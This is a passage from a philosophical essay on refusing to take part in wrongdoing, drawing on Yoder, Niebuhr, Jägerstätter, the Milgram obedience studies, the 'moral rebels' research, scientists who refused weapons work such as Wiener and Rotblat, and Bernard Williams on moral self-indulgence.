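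Adams suggests another reason why a believer need not measure a refusal by its results. An omnipotent God could bring about any consequence without human help, but even God cannot have people's free allegiance unless they choose to give it. Adams finds a similar attitude in the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture in which Krishna tells people to act without attachment to the results and to offer whatever they do to him. In both traditions, God receives the act of refusal even if no other person notices it.

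Yoder wanted the pacifist witness to reach human audiences too. He thought Christians should tell other Christians that nonresistance is for all of them, and call individuals, including politicians, to be reconciled with God. Their message to the state would be different, because he did not expect the state to be pacifist. He thought its job was to protect the innocent and restrain wrongdoers, and he accepted that police action could be legitimate. If a politician asked what to do, Yoder thought the church should first tell him to stop the injustice he was committing.

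Yoder also considered the objection that pacifists become complicit in evil by refusing to resist it. He replied that if involvement were the same as guilt, God would be guilty of every sin, since he made people free and lets them do wrong. This reply is weak because God, as Yoder describes him, intends to judge wrongdoers and defeat evil in the end, while a bystander who watches a murder has no such plan. Yoder could have said more simply that pacifists contribute nothing to the wrongs they decline to stop, so on Lepora and Goodin's account they are not complicit. The victims may still have a complaint against the pacifists for failing to protect them.

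The American theologian Stanley Hauerwas, whom Yoder persuaded to become a pacifist, reached similar conclusions. In an essay published by Duke News and Communications after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he wrote that Christian nonviolence is "not a strategy to rid the world of violence". He thought followers of Christ cannot imagine living any way but nonviolently. When the interviewer in Plough's *We Are the Alternative to War* asked how pacifists could take international conflicts seriously, he answered that he had no foreign policy because he was not a state, and that he did not need a solution to the war in Ukraine to be nonviolent.

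Hauerwas also said that nonviolence is not an end in itself, and that Christians are nonviolent because they worship a crucified Messiah. This fits Anderson and Pildes's advice not to make expression one's goal. But it also means that people cannot use witness to work out which acts are wrong. Yoder and Hauerwas first concluded from the life of Jesus that Christians must not fight, and refusing to fight then bears witness to him.

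### Yoder's abuse

In 2015 the historian Rachel Waltner Goossen published a detailed report on Yoder's abuse and on how Mennonite institutions had responded to it. She estimated that he had abused more than a hundred women. According to Peace Theology's *The challenge of understanding the Yoder sex scandal*, earlier accounts often ended happily, with Yoder reconciled to his seminary and congregation shortly before he died. Hauerwas had written that Yoder had submitted to his church's discipline.

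The seminary where Yoder had taught held a service of apology in 2015. Christian Today's *Great theologians and serious sin* quotes the seminary's president, Sara Wenger Shenk, who said that Mennonite leaders had given in to their desire for a hero. They had been proud of the man who brought international attention to their peace theology, and had failed to listen to the women he was hurting.

Hauerwas responded at length in 2017. Janna Hunter-Bowman, who had taken over Yoder's post at the seminary, objected in The Christian Century's *The opportunity Stanley Hauerwas missed* that he wrote mostly about what he owed Yoder and hardly considered what the women needed. Scarsella's *Not Making Sense* also criticised his response. Hunter-Bowman also argued that Yoder's theology was complicit in the abuse, because his ideal church keeps itself apart from the state and so leaves its members nowhere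 else to turn when someone powerful inside it harms them.

Yoder thought that punishing wrongdoers was part of the state's purpose, so his 1954 essay does not quite forbid a victim to call the police. But he also told Christians to abandon the desire to make themselves "responsible for civil justice", and he wrote in *The Politics of Jesus* that the key to obedience is patience rather than effectiveness. Such teaching could discourage a woman from reporting a revered theologian.

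Mast discusses a related worry that Sarah Coakley finds among feminist scholars, who ask whether anyone should tell women, or people whose power has already been taken by force, to empty themselves as Christ did. Coakley and Mast think such vulnerability can be a way of exercising power. Mast's example is Marian Fisher, an Amish girl who asked the gunman in her school in 2006 to shoot her first. If they are right, this applies only to people who choose the sacrifice for themselves, and gives nobody the authority to ask others to make it.

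Yoder's crimes do not refute his argument about effectiveness, which does not depend on who made it. But they matter more to a theory of witness than they would to a theory in logic. Yoder thought the church shows the world another way to live, so how its members actually live is evidence about whether it does.

### What Niebuhr and McClendon hoped for

Much of Yoder's work was a reply to Reinhold Niebuhr, the most influential American Protestant theologian of the mid-twentieth century. Niebuhr had once opposed war, and he still agreed with pacifists about what Jesus taught. According to McKeogh, Niebuhr thought that selfless love meant never harming anyone, and that a person was guilty even when reluctantly using the least force needed to stop an aggressor.

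Niebuhr disagreed with the pacifists about whether anyone can live by this standard. Crisis Magazine's *Why the Church Is Not Pacifist* summarises his argument that Christianity is more than a law of love, because it also teaches that everyone sins and that evil remains powerful in human hearts. In his view, people who expect love to settle political conflicts act as though the kingdom of God had already arrived. Until it does, he thought, someone has to restrain evil by force, and those who refuse may help a tyrant. In *Christian Faith and the World Crisis*, Niebuhr (1941) warned fellow Christians not to let religious sensitivity obscure the Nazis' intentions, which included annihilating the Jews.

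Niebuhr mainly criticized pacifists who offered nonviolence as a political strategy. He respected those who did not, such as the early Mennonites, who lived by the law of love and left government to others. In 1940 he wrote that Christians who took part in war needed the testimony of such pacifists to keep them from becoming callous to its horrors or forgetting how mixed their own motives were.

Pacifists have not welcomed being valued for their usefulness to others. Hauerwas, in *The End of Just War*, describes the common view that a few pacifists may be useful to remind the people who run the world that they are doing a lesser evil. Yoder complained that this kind of view turns consistent Christianity into a special vocation for a small minority, whom others find useful "if only they don't claim to be right".

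This is a fair complaint. Niebuhr valued the pacifists' testimony for its effect on the people who fought, so he gave them no reason to refuse if nobody was listening. He also could not offer his reason to the pacifists, who refused because they thought Christians must never fight. Anyone who agreed with Niebuhr that Christians sometimes should fight would have had to stop testifying, or continue because it was useful, which is the kind of calculation that witness was supposed to avoid.

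The theologian James McClendon replied to Niebuhr in the 1980s. According to Adams, McClendon thought Christians were called to live the life of the kingdom of God now, and that enough of the kingdom had already arrived for the attempt to make sense. He charged that Niebuhr was "too grimly 'realistic'" about what a Christian community could become. He thought Niebuhr had overemphasised sin and so produced a strategy for sinning with discrimination in a sinful world, when Christians needed a strategy for living a transformed life.

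Niebuhr and McClendon therefore disagreed partly about the facts. Such a disagreement could lead two people who agree on every word of the Sermon on the Mount to give opposite advice. Suppose a village under military occupation must decide whether to join an armed resistance or to refuse all violence and shelter fugitives. McClendon would expect villagers who lived as Christians to be capable of great courage and mutual loyalty, and their example to open up possibilities that nobody could see beforehand. Niebuhr would expect the villagers to become proud of their own goodness, and some to inform on the others when soldiers threatened their children.

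Adams thinks Niebuhr underestimated how far people can change, but that history might support Niebuhr's view over McClendon's, because even the best Christian communities sometimes commit serious sins. The Mennonites' long failure to confront Yoder is an example. Adams leans towards Niebuhr, though his main point is that what it makes sense to do depends on what we can reasonably hope for. He finds a similar disagreement among secular philosophers. John Rawls designed his theory of justice for a society in which people generally comply with its principles, whereas act-utilitarians take other people's actual conduct as given.

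The dispute is about more than hope. Even if the villagers all behaved like saints, soldiers might still burn the next village, and Niebuhr would ask why its people should suffer for the saints' refusal to fight. *When the Politics of Jesus Makes a Difference*, an essay on Religion Online, sides with Yoder and argues that Niebuhr simply assumed that politics must rest on violence. But someone who thinks politics could rest on something else still has to say what the villagers owe their neighbours in the meantime.

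### Franz Jägerstätter

Franz Jägerstätter was a farmer in the Upper Austrian village of St Radegund, with a wife and three small daughters. In 1938 he was the only person in the village to vote against Austria's union with Nazi Germany. He went through army training in 1940 and 1941, returned to his farm, and decided he could not serve again. When the army called him up in early 1943, he reported to the barracks and refused to fight, though he offered to work as a medical orderly. A military court sentenced him to death, and the Nazis beheaded him on 9 August 1943.

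Almost everyone had tried to change Jägerstätter's mind. Neighbours and relatives told him to think of his family, and priests who disliked the regime argued with him, hoping to save his life. The bishop of Linz told him that a private citizen bears little responsibility for his government's actions, and that he had a much greater responsibility for his wife and children. In prison, his lawyer challenged him to name a single bishop who had told Catholics not to serve. He could not, but did not think this affected his own duty. His wife, Franziska, also argued with him at first, but then stood by him.

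Jägerstätter objected to this war, not to every war, so he was not a pacifist in Yoder's sense. He believed the war was unjust because Germany was robbing other peoples, and that by fighting he would help a movement no Catholic could support. He thought Catholics should obey the state unless it ordered them to sin. He loved his family but did not believe that having one entitled him to offend God, and he trusted God to look after them. He also feared for his own soul. A critic could call that self-regarding, but Jägerstätter thought serving would endanger his soul only because it was wrong.

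His case also differs from George's. Another candidate was ready to take George's laboratory job, but by 1943 the German army was taking nearly every man it could find, so Jägerstätter's refusal left it with one soldier fewer. His refusal seemed futile because one soldier hardly matters in an army of millions, but Glover's example of the bandits and the beans shows that it is a mistake to treat a small difference as no difference. Glover's argument does not show, however, that keeping one soldier out of the army was worth a man's life.

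For years hardly anyone outside the district had heard of Jägerstätter, and many people at home thought he had abandoned his family for nothing. Then Gordon Zahn, an American Catholic sociologist who had been a conscientious objector in the Second World War, came across the story while studying how German Catholics had supported Hitler's wars. He interviewed people who had known Jägerstätter and published *In Solitary Witness* in 1964. The next year Thomas Roberts, a retired archbishop of Bombay, put the case before the Second Vatican Council. The council later asked governments to make humane provision for people who refuse to bear arms, though it is hard to tell how much Roberts influenced this. Young American Catholics read Zahn's book as they decided whether to fight in Vietnam. In 2007 the Catholic Church beatified Jägerstätter as a martyr.

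If Jägerstätter was right to refuse, he was right in 1943, for reasons he had then, and his later influence did not make him right. Suppose a farmer in the next valley had refused for the same reasons and died on the same day, but a fire had destroyed his papers and nobody had ever heard of him. It would be absurd to conclude that Jägerstätter was right and the other farmer wrong, when they differed only in that one man's papers survived and a sociologist took an interest in them.

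A consequentialist could reply that Jägerstätter had some chance of influencing people, and that a small chance of doing great good can be worth taking. But in 1943 he had no reason to expect that someone like Gordon Zahn would write about him, while his family's loss was almost certain. We are also likely to overestimate such chances, because the refusals we know about are mostly those that somebody recorded and admired. And Zahn's readers would probably have admired him less if he had refused in order to influence people, since what impressed them was that he went to his death expecting nobody to follow him.

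His later influence shows that the people who called his refusal useless were too confident. They knew he couldn't stop the war and inferred that he would achieve nothing at all. Their mistake is a good reason to be cautious about calling other refusals futile, though it doesn't give anyone a reason to refuse.

### Witness without God

A secular refuser can't rely on Yoder's assurance that God will turn faithful defeats into victory, and Yoder's argument depends heavily on that assurance. Yoder could trust God to raise the victims of injustice and judge their killers. Without that belief, nothing makes up for the deaths of people whom someone declined to protect. In Jim's case, Yoder's absolute nonresistance would presumably forbid him to shoot the one captive, and twenty people would die. Someone who adopts the idea of witness without the theology has to find a limit for it elsewhere.

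A secular reader can more easily accept Yoder's doubts about steering history, since people can see that grand plans go wrong without believing in God. How much these doubts help George depends on what he is trying to predict. The older chemist doesn't need a theory of history to know that his laboratory will fill a vacancy. It is harder to know whether George, if he took the job, would still be slowing the research ten years later or would have been promoted and grown used to it. A refuser who distrusts predictions also can't be very sure that his example will inspire anyone.

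The idea of showing another way to live does not depend on God either. Harder describes Yoder's suggestion that churches can pioneer schools and other services because they don't need to be sure these will work, whereas public agencies can less easily risk failure. A group of chemists who all refused weapons work and supported one another through unemployment might do something similar by showing that a chemist can make a living without such work. George has no such group, so he could show only that it is possible to refuse, and his wife might answer that the children's situation shows the harm refusing does.

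*A Niebuhrian pacifism for an imperfect world* tries to combine Niebuhr's pessimism with pacifism. It proposes that pacifists accept that political violence may always be possible but refuse to endorse it morally, a position that doesn't depend on any promise of victory. George could likewise accept that governments will go on preparing for chemical war and still refuse to approve of it. But as with Anscombe's objection to praising Truman, he could withhold his approval and still take the job.

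The secular refuser also loses the audience that a believer always has. If the bookkeeper declines the laboratory's offer and no other person ever learns why, a believer can say that she has testified before God. Without God, it is hard to see whom she has testified to. Her refusal can still express her opposition, since expression needs no audience. But to testify without God, she would have to tell somebody, and whether that person understood her would depend on more than her sincerity.

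## What other people understand by a refusal

Suppose the bookkeeper does tell a friend that she has turned down the laboratory. The friend may conclude that she objects to chemical weapons, that the pay was poor, or that she has become fussy about work. Her refusal can express her opposition whatever the friend thinks, but it communicates that opposition only if the friend recognises what she meant.

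### How not doing something can be a message

Philosophical work on silence is useful here, since keeping silent, like refusing, consists in not doing something. In *Eloquent Silences*, Tanesini (2017) asks how people can mean anything by silence when all silences, taken by themselves, are the same. When a dissident says nothing to interrogators who demand the names of other activists, everyone present understands what she means. In 2011, because their chancellor had called the police to an earlier protest, hundreds of students at the University of California, Davis, sat silently along the path she had to walk, and everyone there understood their silence too.

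Tanesini explains that a silence usually gets its meaning from what came just before it. Conversations contain pairs, such as a question and its answer, or an offer and its acceptance or refusal. If a man asks a friend whether she is still angry with him and she doesn't reply, he knows what he was trying to get her to say, so he can work out what she means by not saying it.

A job offer calls for an answer, so if George never replied to the older chemist's offer, the chemist would eventually understand that George was not coming. But he would not know why, since George might have wanted a higher salary. The dissident's interrogators can more easily infer her reason for refusing to name her comrades, because money is rarely the reason for such a refusal.

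Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit and Sanford Goldberg, hold that a speaker may normally take silence as acceptance. Tanesini replies that they treat two kinds of behaviour as one. Someone who lets a remark pass and carries on chatting does suggest that all is well, but someone who falls pointedly silent when it is her turn to speak suggests that something has gone wrong. In an example Tanesini takes from the philosopher Paul Grice, a guest at a tea party calls an absent woman an old bag, and an appalled silence follows before anyone mentions the weather. If the others had argued with him, they would have treated his remark as worth discussing.

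A refusal can be pointed in the same way. If a chemist goes through the interviews, hears what the work involves and then gets up to leave, the others will at least wonder why, because they expected the process to continue.

Grice also distinguished telling people something from letting them know it. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, she can see for herself that John is dead, without relying on what Herod intends her to believe. Tanesini thinks silences often work partly like this. The friend who won't answer shows her anger as well as conveying it. Showing doesn't require the audience to trust anyone, which matters to people whose word others tend to discount. Tanesini gives the example of a man who hears a woman say no to his advances and understands that she is refusing, but still doesn't believe she is serious.

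George can show the older chemist that he will not work at the laboratory, but the chemist has to take George's word for the reason or infer it from the circumstances.

### Why cost makes a refusal easier to read

The most useful circumstance for interpreting a refusal is often what the person gives up by refusing. Suppose an observer thinks that one chemist in five objects to weapons work. Objectors turn down 80% of offers from weapons laboratories, and other chemists turn down 20% for ordinary reasons such as the commute. Out of 100 chemists with offers, 16 objectors and 16 others will decline, so a refusal has a one in two chance of coming from an objector.

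Now suppose the laboratory pays twice as much as any other employer. Only 40% of the objectors now decline, and the share of other chemists who decline falls to 2%, because hardly any of them turn down that much money. Of the 100 chemists, 8 objectors and on average 1.6 others decline, so the chance that a given refusal came from an objector rises to 8 in 9.6, or about 83%. The higher pay makes principled refusals rarer but easier to recognise.

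This helps only if the observer knows what the person gave up by refusing. The older chemist knows how badly George needs the money, but a stranger who heard only that George had declined would not.

Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) found evidence of a similar effect in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*. They studied a campaign to get households in 58 Connecticut towns to install solar panels. Volunteer organisers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than organisers who had not. Organisers with panels may have been keener or more persuasive, so the researchers also ran three randomised survey experiments with 1,805 people in total. Participants were more willing to install panels when the organiser had done so, apparently because they took it as a sign that the organiser believed in the panels.

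The organisers were promoting something rather than refusing it, and they also explained its merits to their neighbours. The closest parallel is a chemist who turns down weapons work and then campaigns against it. Her refusal should make her more persuasive than a campaigner who works for the laboratory, but if she declined and said nothing more, people would have no message to believe.

An observer also cannot learn everything about a refuser's motive from what she gave up. The sacrifice shows that she had a strong reason, but Martin, who refused so that nobody could blame him, might give up as much money as Ruth, who refused for the victims' sake.

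### Whether people follow a refuser

Psychologists have tested whether one person's refusal changes what others do. The best-known experiments are Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience at Yale. An experimenter told participants to give a man electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, using a machine with 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

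*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) described a variation with two more actors, who posed as fellow participants and helped run the test. One refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. The experimenter then told the real participant to carry on alone. Only 4 of the 40 real participants went to 450 volts.

People usually compare this figure with the 26 of 40 in the first experiment, but in that version the victim did not cry out. The closest match is a version in which the participant worked alone and could hear the victim screaming in the next room. In that version 25 of 40 obeyed to the end, so changing the comparison makes almost no difference. In *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry checked the totals against Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

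Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that refusal by peers was among the strongest influences on obedience. Peers who urged the participant on had much less effect, and 29 of 40 participants in that condition obeyed fully. But only one condition included peers who refused. Recordings also show that the experimenter often departed from his script, and many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real.

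In another of these conditions, the participant only read out the test words while an actor pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. Perhaps they did not think of reading words as hurting anyone. If people generally see supporting roles this way, the bookkeeper will need to explain her refusal more fully than a chemist would, since her friends may not regard keeping accounts as taking part in weapons research.

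Refusing peers had a similar effect in a Dutch experiment that used no electric shocks. Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers told participants to make unsettling remarks to a job applicant during a test that supposedly decided whether he would be hired. About 92% made all the remarks, but only about 16% did so when two peers had refused.

Seeing one person refuse may not be enough to make others refuse. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's obedience experiment but stopped everyone at 150 volts, to spare them the distress that many of the original participants had suffered. Working alone, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to go past that point. Another 30 people first watched an actor refuse, and 19 of them (63%) were still ready to go on. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a moderate rise in obedience to a drop of almost 30 percentage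 points.

Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, points out three differences that make Burger's result hard to compare with Milgram's. Burger used one refuser instead of two, the actor refused less dramatically, and he refused before the participant had pressed any switches. Burger's experiment also ended at 150 volts, the point at which Milgram's first actor walked out, so Burger could not have observed most of what Milgram did.

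Miller also suggests that Burger's participants may not have felt much conflict yet. Milgram's participants were increasingly desperate for a way out, and their peers gave them one. If so, a refusal influences people most when they already want to stop. A chemist who has been lying awake over his work on nerve gas might leave when a colleague does, but one who has never worried about it might not ask why she left.

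These experiments measured what people did, which is an imperfect guide to what they understood. Milgram thought the actors' defiance influenced participants in several ways, including by suggesting that giving the shocks was wrong and by showing that little happened to people who disobeyed. Someone who stopped because refusing looked safe may have learned nothing about what the refusers stood for.

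### Whether people resent a refuser

In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) asked some participants to give a speech against their own opinions. Those who gave it disliked a person who had refused on principle to do the same. People who had not been involved preferred the refuser to someone who had complied.

A second study used a racist task, in which participants chose the most likely culprit from three burglary suspects. The researchers had written the descriptions so that the evidence pointed to the only black man. Participants then saw a form that another student had supposedly filled in, refusing to choose because the task was offensive. *Do-gooder derogation* (2011), a later paper by Julia Minson and Monin, recounts that observers liked this student better than one who had accused the black suspect. Participants who had just accused him themselves had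 the opposite preference.

Monin and colleagues think the people who had complied felt judged. The more they expected the refuser to look down on them, the more they disliked him. They read his objection as a comment on their own conduct, although he had written it on a form for the experimenter and had not mentioned them. A refuser can therefore communicate more than she intends, and to people she was not addressing. If George told the older chemist that he could not work on such weapons, the chemist might well hear an accusation, since he does that kind of work himself.

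In the fourth study, participants who first wrote about a personal quality they were proud of did not reject the refuser. The Reproducibility Project, a large effort to repeat published psychology experiments, failed to find this effect. Reinhart (2017), in *Resenting moral rebels*, describes the repeat, which had 75 online participants. Of these, 20 saw a form from someone who had complied and 55 saw a refusal, about half of them after writing about a quality they valued. Bressan (2019), in *Confounds in “Failed” Replications*, thinks it was a poor test. The original participants spent eight minutes on their essays and typically wrote 112 words, while the online participants typically wrote 29. The supposed fellow student was also about 15 years younger or older than the typical participant, so he was hardly a peer. These complaints are reasonable, but they don't show that a better repeat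 would have succeeded.

The failure casts doubt on whether boosting people's self-regard reduces their resentment. All 75 participants had done the task, so the failure doesn't bear on the more important finding that people who complied react differently from people who only watched.

A later experiment supports that finding. Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen (2018), in *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?*, told people about shops that sell groceries without packaging. They asked half of them to sign and share a petition for more such shops, which 84% declined to do. Then everyone read about Tim, a fictional student who had signed it, either to help the environment or to save money. The researchers left out the few people who had agreed to sign, and analysed the answers of 214 participants. These were the average ratings of Tim on a scale from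 1 to 7:

| | Tim signed for the environment | Tim signed to save money |
|---|---|---|
| People who had declined to sign | 4.41 | 5.08 |
| People who had not been asked | 5.65 | 4.98 |

Those who had declined also felt less satisfied with themselves after reading about the environmentally minded Tim than after reading about the thrifty one. Tim had only signed a petition, which is quite different from giving up a job, and the participants were recruited through a chain of Facebook contacts. But Bolderdijk and colleagues also cite an experiment about a refusal, in which meat-eaters were harsher toward a vegetarian who avoided meat for the animals' sake than toward one who avoided it because of the taste.

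People can't understand a principled refusal unless they know the reason for it, but a moral reason makes those who went along feel accused. Ruth's colleagues would probably like her better if she gave a practical reason, such as a long commute.

Reactions also depend on the refuser's position. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) note that earlier research on workplaces gave conflicting answers, since objectors can win approval by reaffirming values their colleagues share. In three experiments, they found that people thought better of an objector, and punished her less, if she had authority in the organisation. People seem to expect bosses to raise moral objections and juniors to do the work they are given. George, who is young and unemployed, could expect less sympathy than an eminent chemist who declined the same work.

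Monin's results seem to conflict with Milgram's, since Milgram's participants were taking part in the wrong and most of them followed the refusers. Timing may explain the difference. Milgram's participants could still stop, whereas Monin's had already finished the task and could only defend what they had done or regret it. People can also resent someone and follow her anyway. If timing does matter, a refusal should most influence people who have yet to decide. For George, that would mean students choosing a field rather than chemists with twenty years in weapons research.

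### Wiener, the Göttingen Eighteen and the Star Wars pledge

Scientists who publicly refused weapons work met these conditions to different degrees. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on anti-aircraft prediction during the Second World War. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers to use in developing guided missiles. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947 under the title *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information is not necessarily innocent, and that he would not publish any further work that might do damage in the hands of militarists.

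Wiener knew that the company could get the paper without him, and described this part of his refusal as a protest "pro forma". He still wanted other scientists to read the letter so that they could decide for themselves if they faced similar requests. Many did read it, and Albert Einstein publicly supported him, but missile research continued. Wiener's reasons were clear, but few scientists had his fame or his secure post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so junior engineers could admire him and still doubt that they could risk following his example.

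In April 1957 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. His government wanted them for its new army. A week later, 18 leading nuclear scientists, now known as the Göttingen Eighteen, published a declaration in which they explained how destructive these weapons were and said that none of them would help to make, test or use them. The group included Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg. Nobody had offered them such work, so the public could not infer their meaning from an offer they had turned down, and they had to state it.

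The declaration was front-page news. Adenauer complained that the scientists were meddling in matters they did not understand, then invited several of them to Bonn for talks. His party won an absolute majority that September, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. The declaration contributed to a large protest movement that grew up that spring. West Germany never built its own bomb, but it had already promised not to in 1954, so the Eighteen don't deserve much credit for that.

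The largest refusal concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Ronald Reagan's plan to defend against nuclear missiles. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois circulated a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. By the following spring about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments. The organisers said openly that they hoped to persuade the public and Congress.

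Many signatories gave up little by signing, since they were unlikely to get such money or had other grants. The pledge was persuasive because the physicists were qualified to judge whether the defence would work as promised, and they said it would not, even though their profession stood to gain from saying the opposite. Officials replied that they had far more applications than they could fund, so the pledge did not leave the programme short of researchers. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan requested, but it had other reasons for doing so, including the cost, and it is hard to tell how much the pledge contributed.

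### Influence and expression

All three groups wanted to influence people, and to some extent they did. Anyone deciding whether to refuse should take such influence into account. But influence is a consequence of refusing, so it can be a reason to refuse without showing that expression matters in itself.

Influence also doesn't depend on whether a refusal expresses what it seems to. If Ruth and Martin published their identical letters in a newspaper, Martin's might persuade as many chemists as hers. A complete fraud who invented an offer to look principled might persuade more than either if he wrote well. Frauds tend to get caught, but otherwise someone who values refusals only for their influence has no reason to prefer Ruth's.

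To see whether expression has value of its own, we need a refusal that influenced nobody. The physicist Joseph Rotblat's refusal came close. He was a Pole working in Britain when the war began, and he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

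Almost nobody knew why Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. According to his own account, *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), security officers at Los Alamos had a file that accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was false, but James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, asked him not to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone. They agreed he would say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, whom he had last seen in Poland in 1939. The worry was real, so the story was easy to believe. The few people who paid attention to his departure therefore thought he was worried about his wife or might be a spy. The work went on without him, and seven months later the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

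Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995. His departure became famous and has probably influenced many scientists since. But, as with Jägerstätter's refusal, we have to ask whether it had any value at the time.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined the bomb project because of Hitler, and they stayed when that reason no longer applied. Rotblat thought that most of them were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and that others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. By leaving, he acted on the reason he had given for joining. In Anderson and Pildes's sense, his departure arguably expressed his view that only the danger of a German bomb could justify the work, even though he was helping to hide that view from everyone around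 him.

Still, the bookkeeper's case is a cleaner test than Rotblat's. Rotblat was a skilled physicist, and by leaving he stopped contributing to a weapon he no longer thought was justified. Someone who cares about complicity can approve of that without giving any weight to what his leaving expressed. It is also hard to set aside what we know about Hiroshima and his later life when judging his departure.

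## Whether refusing for expressive reasons is self-regarding

Joseph Rotblat can hardly have left the bomb project to be admired, since he let people think he was leaving because of his wife. But people can also refuse in order to admire themselves, which requires no audience. Williams called this motive moral self-indulgence. The bookkeeper who turns down the laboratory in private can be suspected of it as much as anyone else.

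### What makes a motive self-indulgent

Glover described the fault as a possessive attitude towards one's own virtue. Williams asked what this accusation adds to the complaint that someone acted on a moral reason and made things worse. If it added nothing, the critics of refusal would only be restating utilitarianism in harsher terms.

He showed that each can be true without the other. A man may die courageously doing what he thinks is his duty, in a project that does more harm than good. We might call him rash or foolish, but not self-indulgent, partly because he lost his own life. Conversely, a utilitarian may abandon someone who depends on him because he can do more good elsewhere. If he doesn't seem to care much about the people he has gone to help either, we may suspect that he mainly cares about being someone who cares about people.

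The fault of self-indulgence is a reflexive concern, meaning a concern with oneself. Williams's example was Tristan, the lover in the medieval legend. A man may behave recklessly because he loves Isolde or because he wants to see himself as a great Tristan. Generosity, loyalty and a utilitarian's concern for everyone's welfare can go wrong in the same way. If George took the job and admired himself for being willing to do morally distasteful work, he would be as self-indulgent as any refuser could be.

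A person can think about virtue without being self-indulgent. If she is unsure what to do, she may ask what a generous person would do, and then do it. Williams found this an odd way to deliberate, but harmless because she is thinking of an ideal generous person rather than of herself. She becomes self-indulgent when she thinks less about what is needed than about expressing her own generosity, and enjoys the thought of having expressed it. A generous person may enjoy helping too, but she takes pleasure in how things will turn out.

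This is awkward for George's defender, who values refusal because it expresses what the refuser stands for. If George declines with that in mind, he looks like the person Williams was describing. Anderson and Pildes's advice not to make expression one's goal would help him. Williams similarly denied that integrity is a motive. People with integrity act from the concerns that are most deeply theirs, and those concerns are about other things. George's concern is chemical warfare, and if he declined with the thought that he must preserve his integrity, he would be thinking about himself instead.

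Williams took the same view of Solzhenitsyn's "not through me". Someone who says this is thinking about his own part in the matter, and so to some extent about himself. But the phrase alone doesn't show why he refuses, so critics can't fault him just for saying it. He may be afraid of pollution, which in some circumstances is a kind of cowardice. He may be too proud to let other people make him act by giving him reasons to, though Williams thought that bare pride would be arbitrary when the interests of innocent people are at stake. Or he may be refusing to let other people's threats or example push him into something he has good reasons not to do.

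### What the refuser is attending to

We can turn Williams's account into a test of whether a refuser is attending to the wrong and its victims or to herself. Her reaction to changed circumstances might settle this, though her own explanation won't. Imagine that a third chemist, Clara, turns down the job that Ruth and Martin declined, because she likes to think of herself as the kind of chemist who would. A week later the laboratory apologises for sending the wrong description and explains that the post is in a group developing an antidote to nerve gas. Ruth is relieved and asks whether it is still open. Clara is a little disappointed, because it turns out there was no wrong for her to refuse. Martin only wanted to be safe from blame, so he asks for the new description in writing.

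Only Ruth passes. Martin is worried about what others will say and isn't thinking about the victims. He still isn't self-indulgent in Williams's sense, because his worry is about other people's opinions and he need not admire himself.

How much a refuser gives up is also some evidence of her motive. Williams thought that people can make a sacrifice while contemplating their own virtue, but that a large sacrifice leaves less room for it. He also warned that it is not at all easy to tell which motive someone is acting on, whether in other people or in oneself. Many refusers probably have several motives. Someone who feels rather pleased with herself afterwards has done nothing suspect if she would have refused anyway.

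Ruth might think only of the victims and still misjudge what would help them. A utilitarian could therefore accept that her motive was good, and even be glad there are chemists like her, but insist that she did the wrong thing.

Williams thought this position was unstable. Someone who truly hates helping to make such weapons can't put the feeling aside whenever doing so would have better consequences, because the feeling is part of how she decides what to do. If we want such people in the world, we have to want people who will sometimes do what the utilitarian calls wrong. The purpose of the utilitarian's criticism of Ruth is then hard to say, since the utilitarian doesn't mean that she should have deliberated better or that her parents should have raised her differently.

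This is a good defence of Ruth's character if her disposition is worth having, but a disposition that never gives way may not be. A horror of killing that left Jim unable even to consider saving nineteen people, for example, would be harder to value.

### Being an ally

Adams was more willing to let people act for expressive reasons. He thought that loving something includes wanting to find significant ways of being for it, so someone who hates nerve gas will naturally look for ways to be against it. But he admitted that such a reason may seem self-regarding. What an action expresses usually affects other people less than what it causes, and he thought this was why people often call the desire for clean hands selfish. He also agreed that it would be selfish to give expression "an invariable precedence" over consequences.

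He replied that the critic takes too narrow a view of what people want from one another. If we were only competitors, we would care only whether other people were useful to us or in our way. But we also care about each other as partners and friends, so what other people are for and against matters to us because it affects whom we can join with. On this view, a good person is not only useful to have around but also an ally of everyone who loves the good.

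Many public refusals seem to matter to people other than the refuser. A Jewish family in Germany in the 1930s had reason to care which of its neighbours refused to give the Hitler salute, even if none of them could have protected the family. Some of the benefit was practical, since the family would know whom it could talk to, but most people would also rather live among neighbours who do not want them gone.

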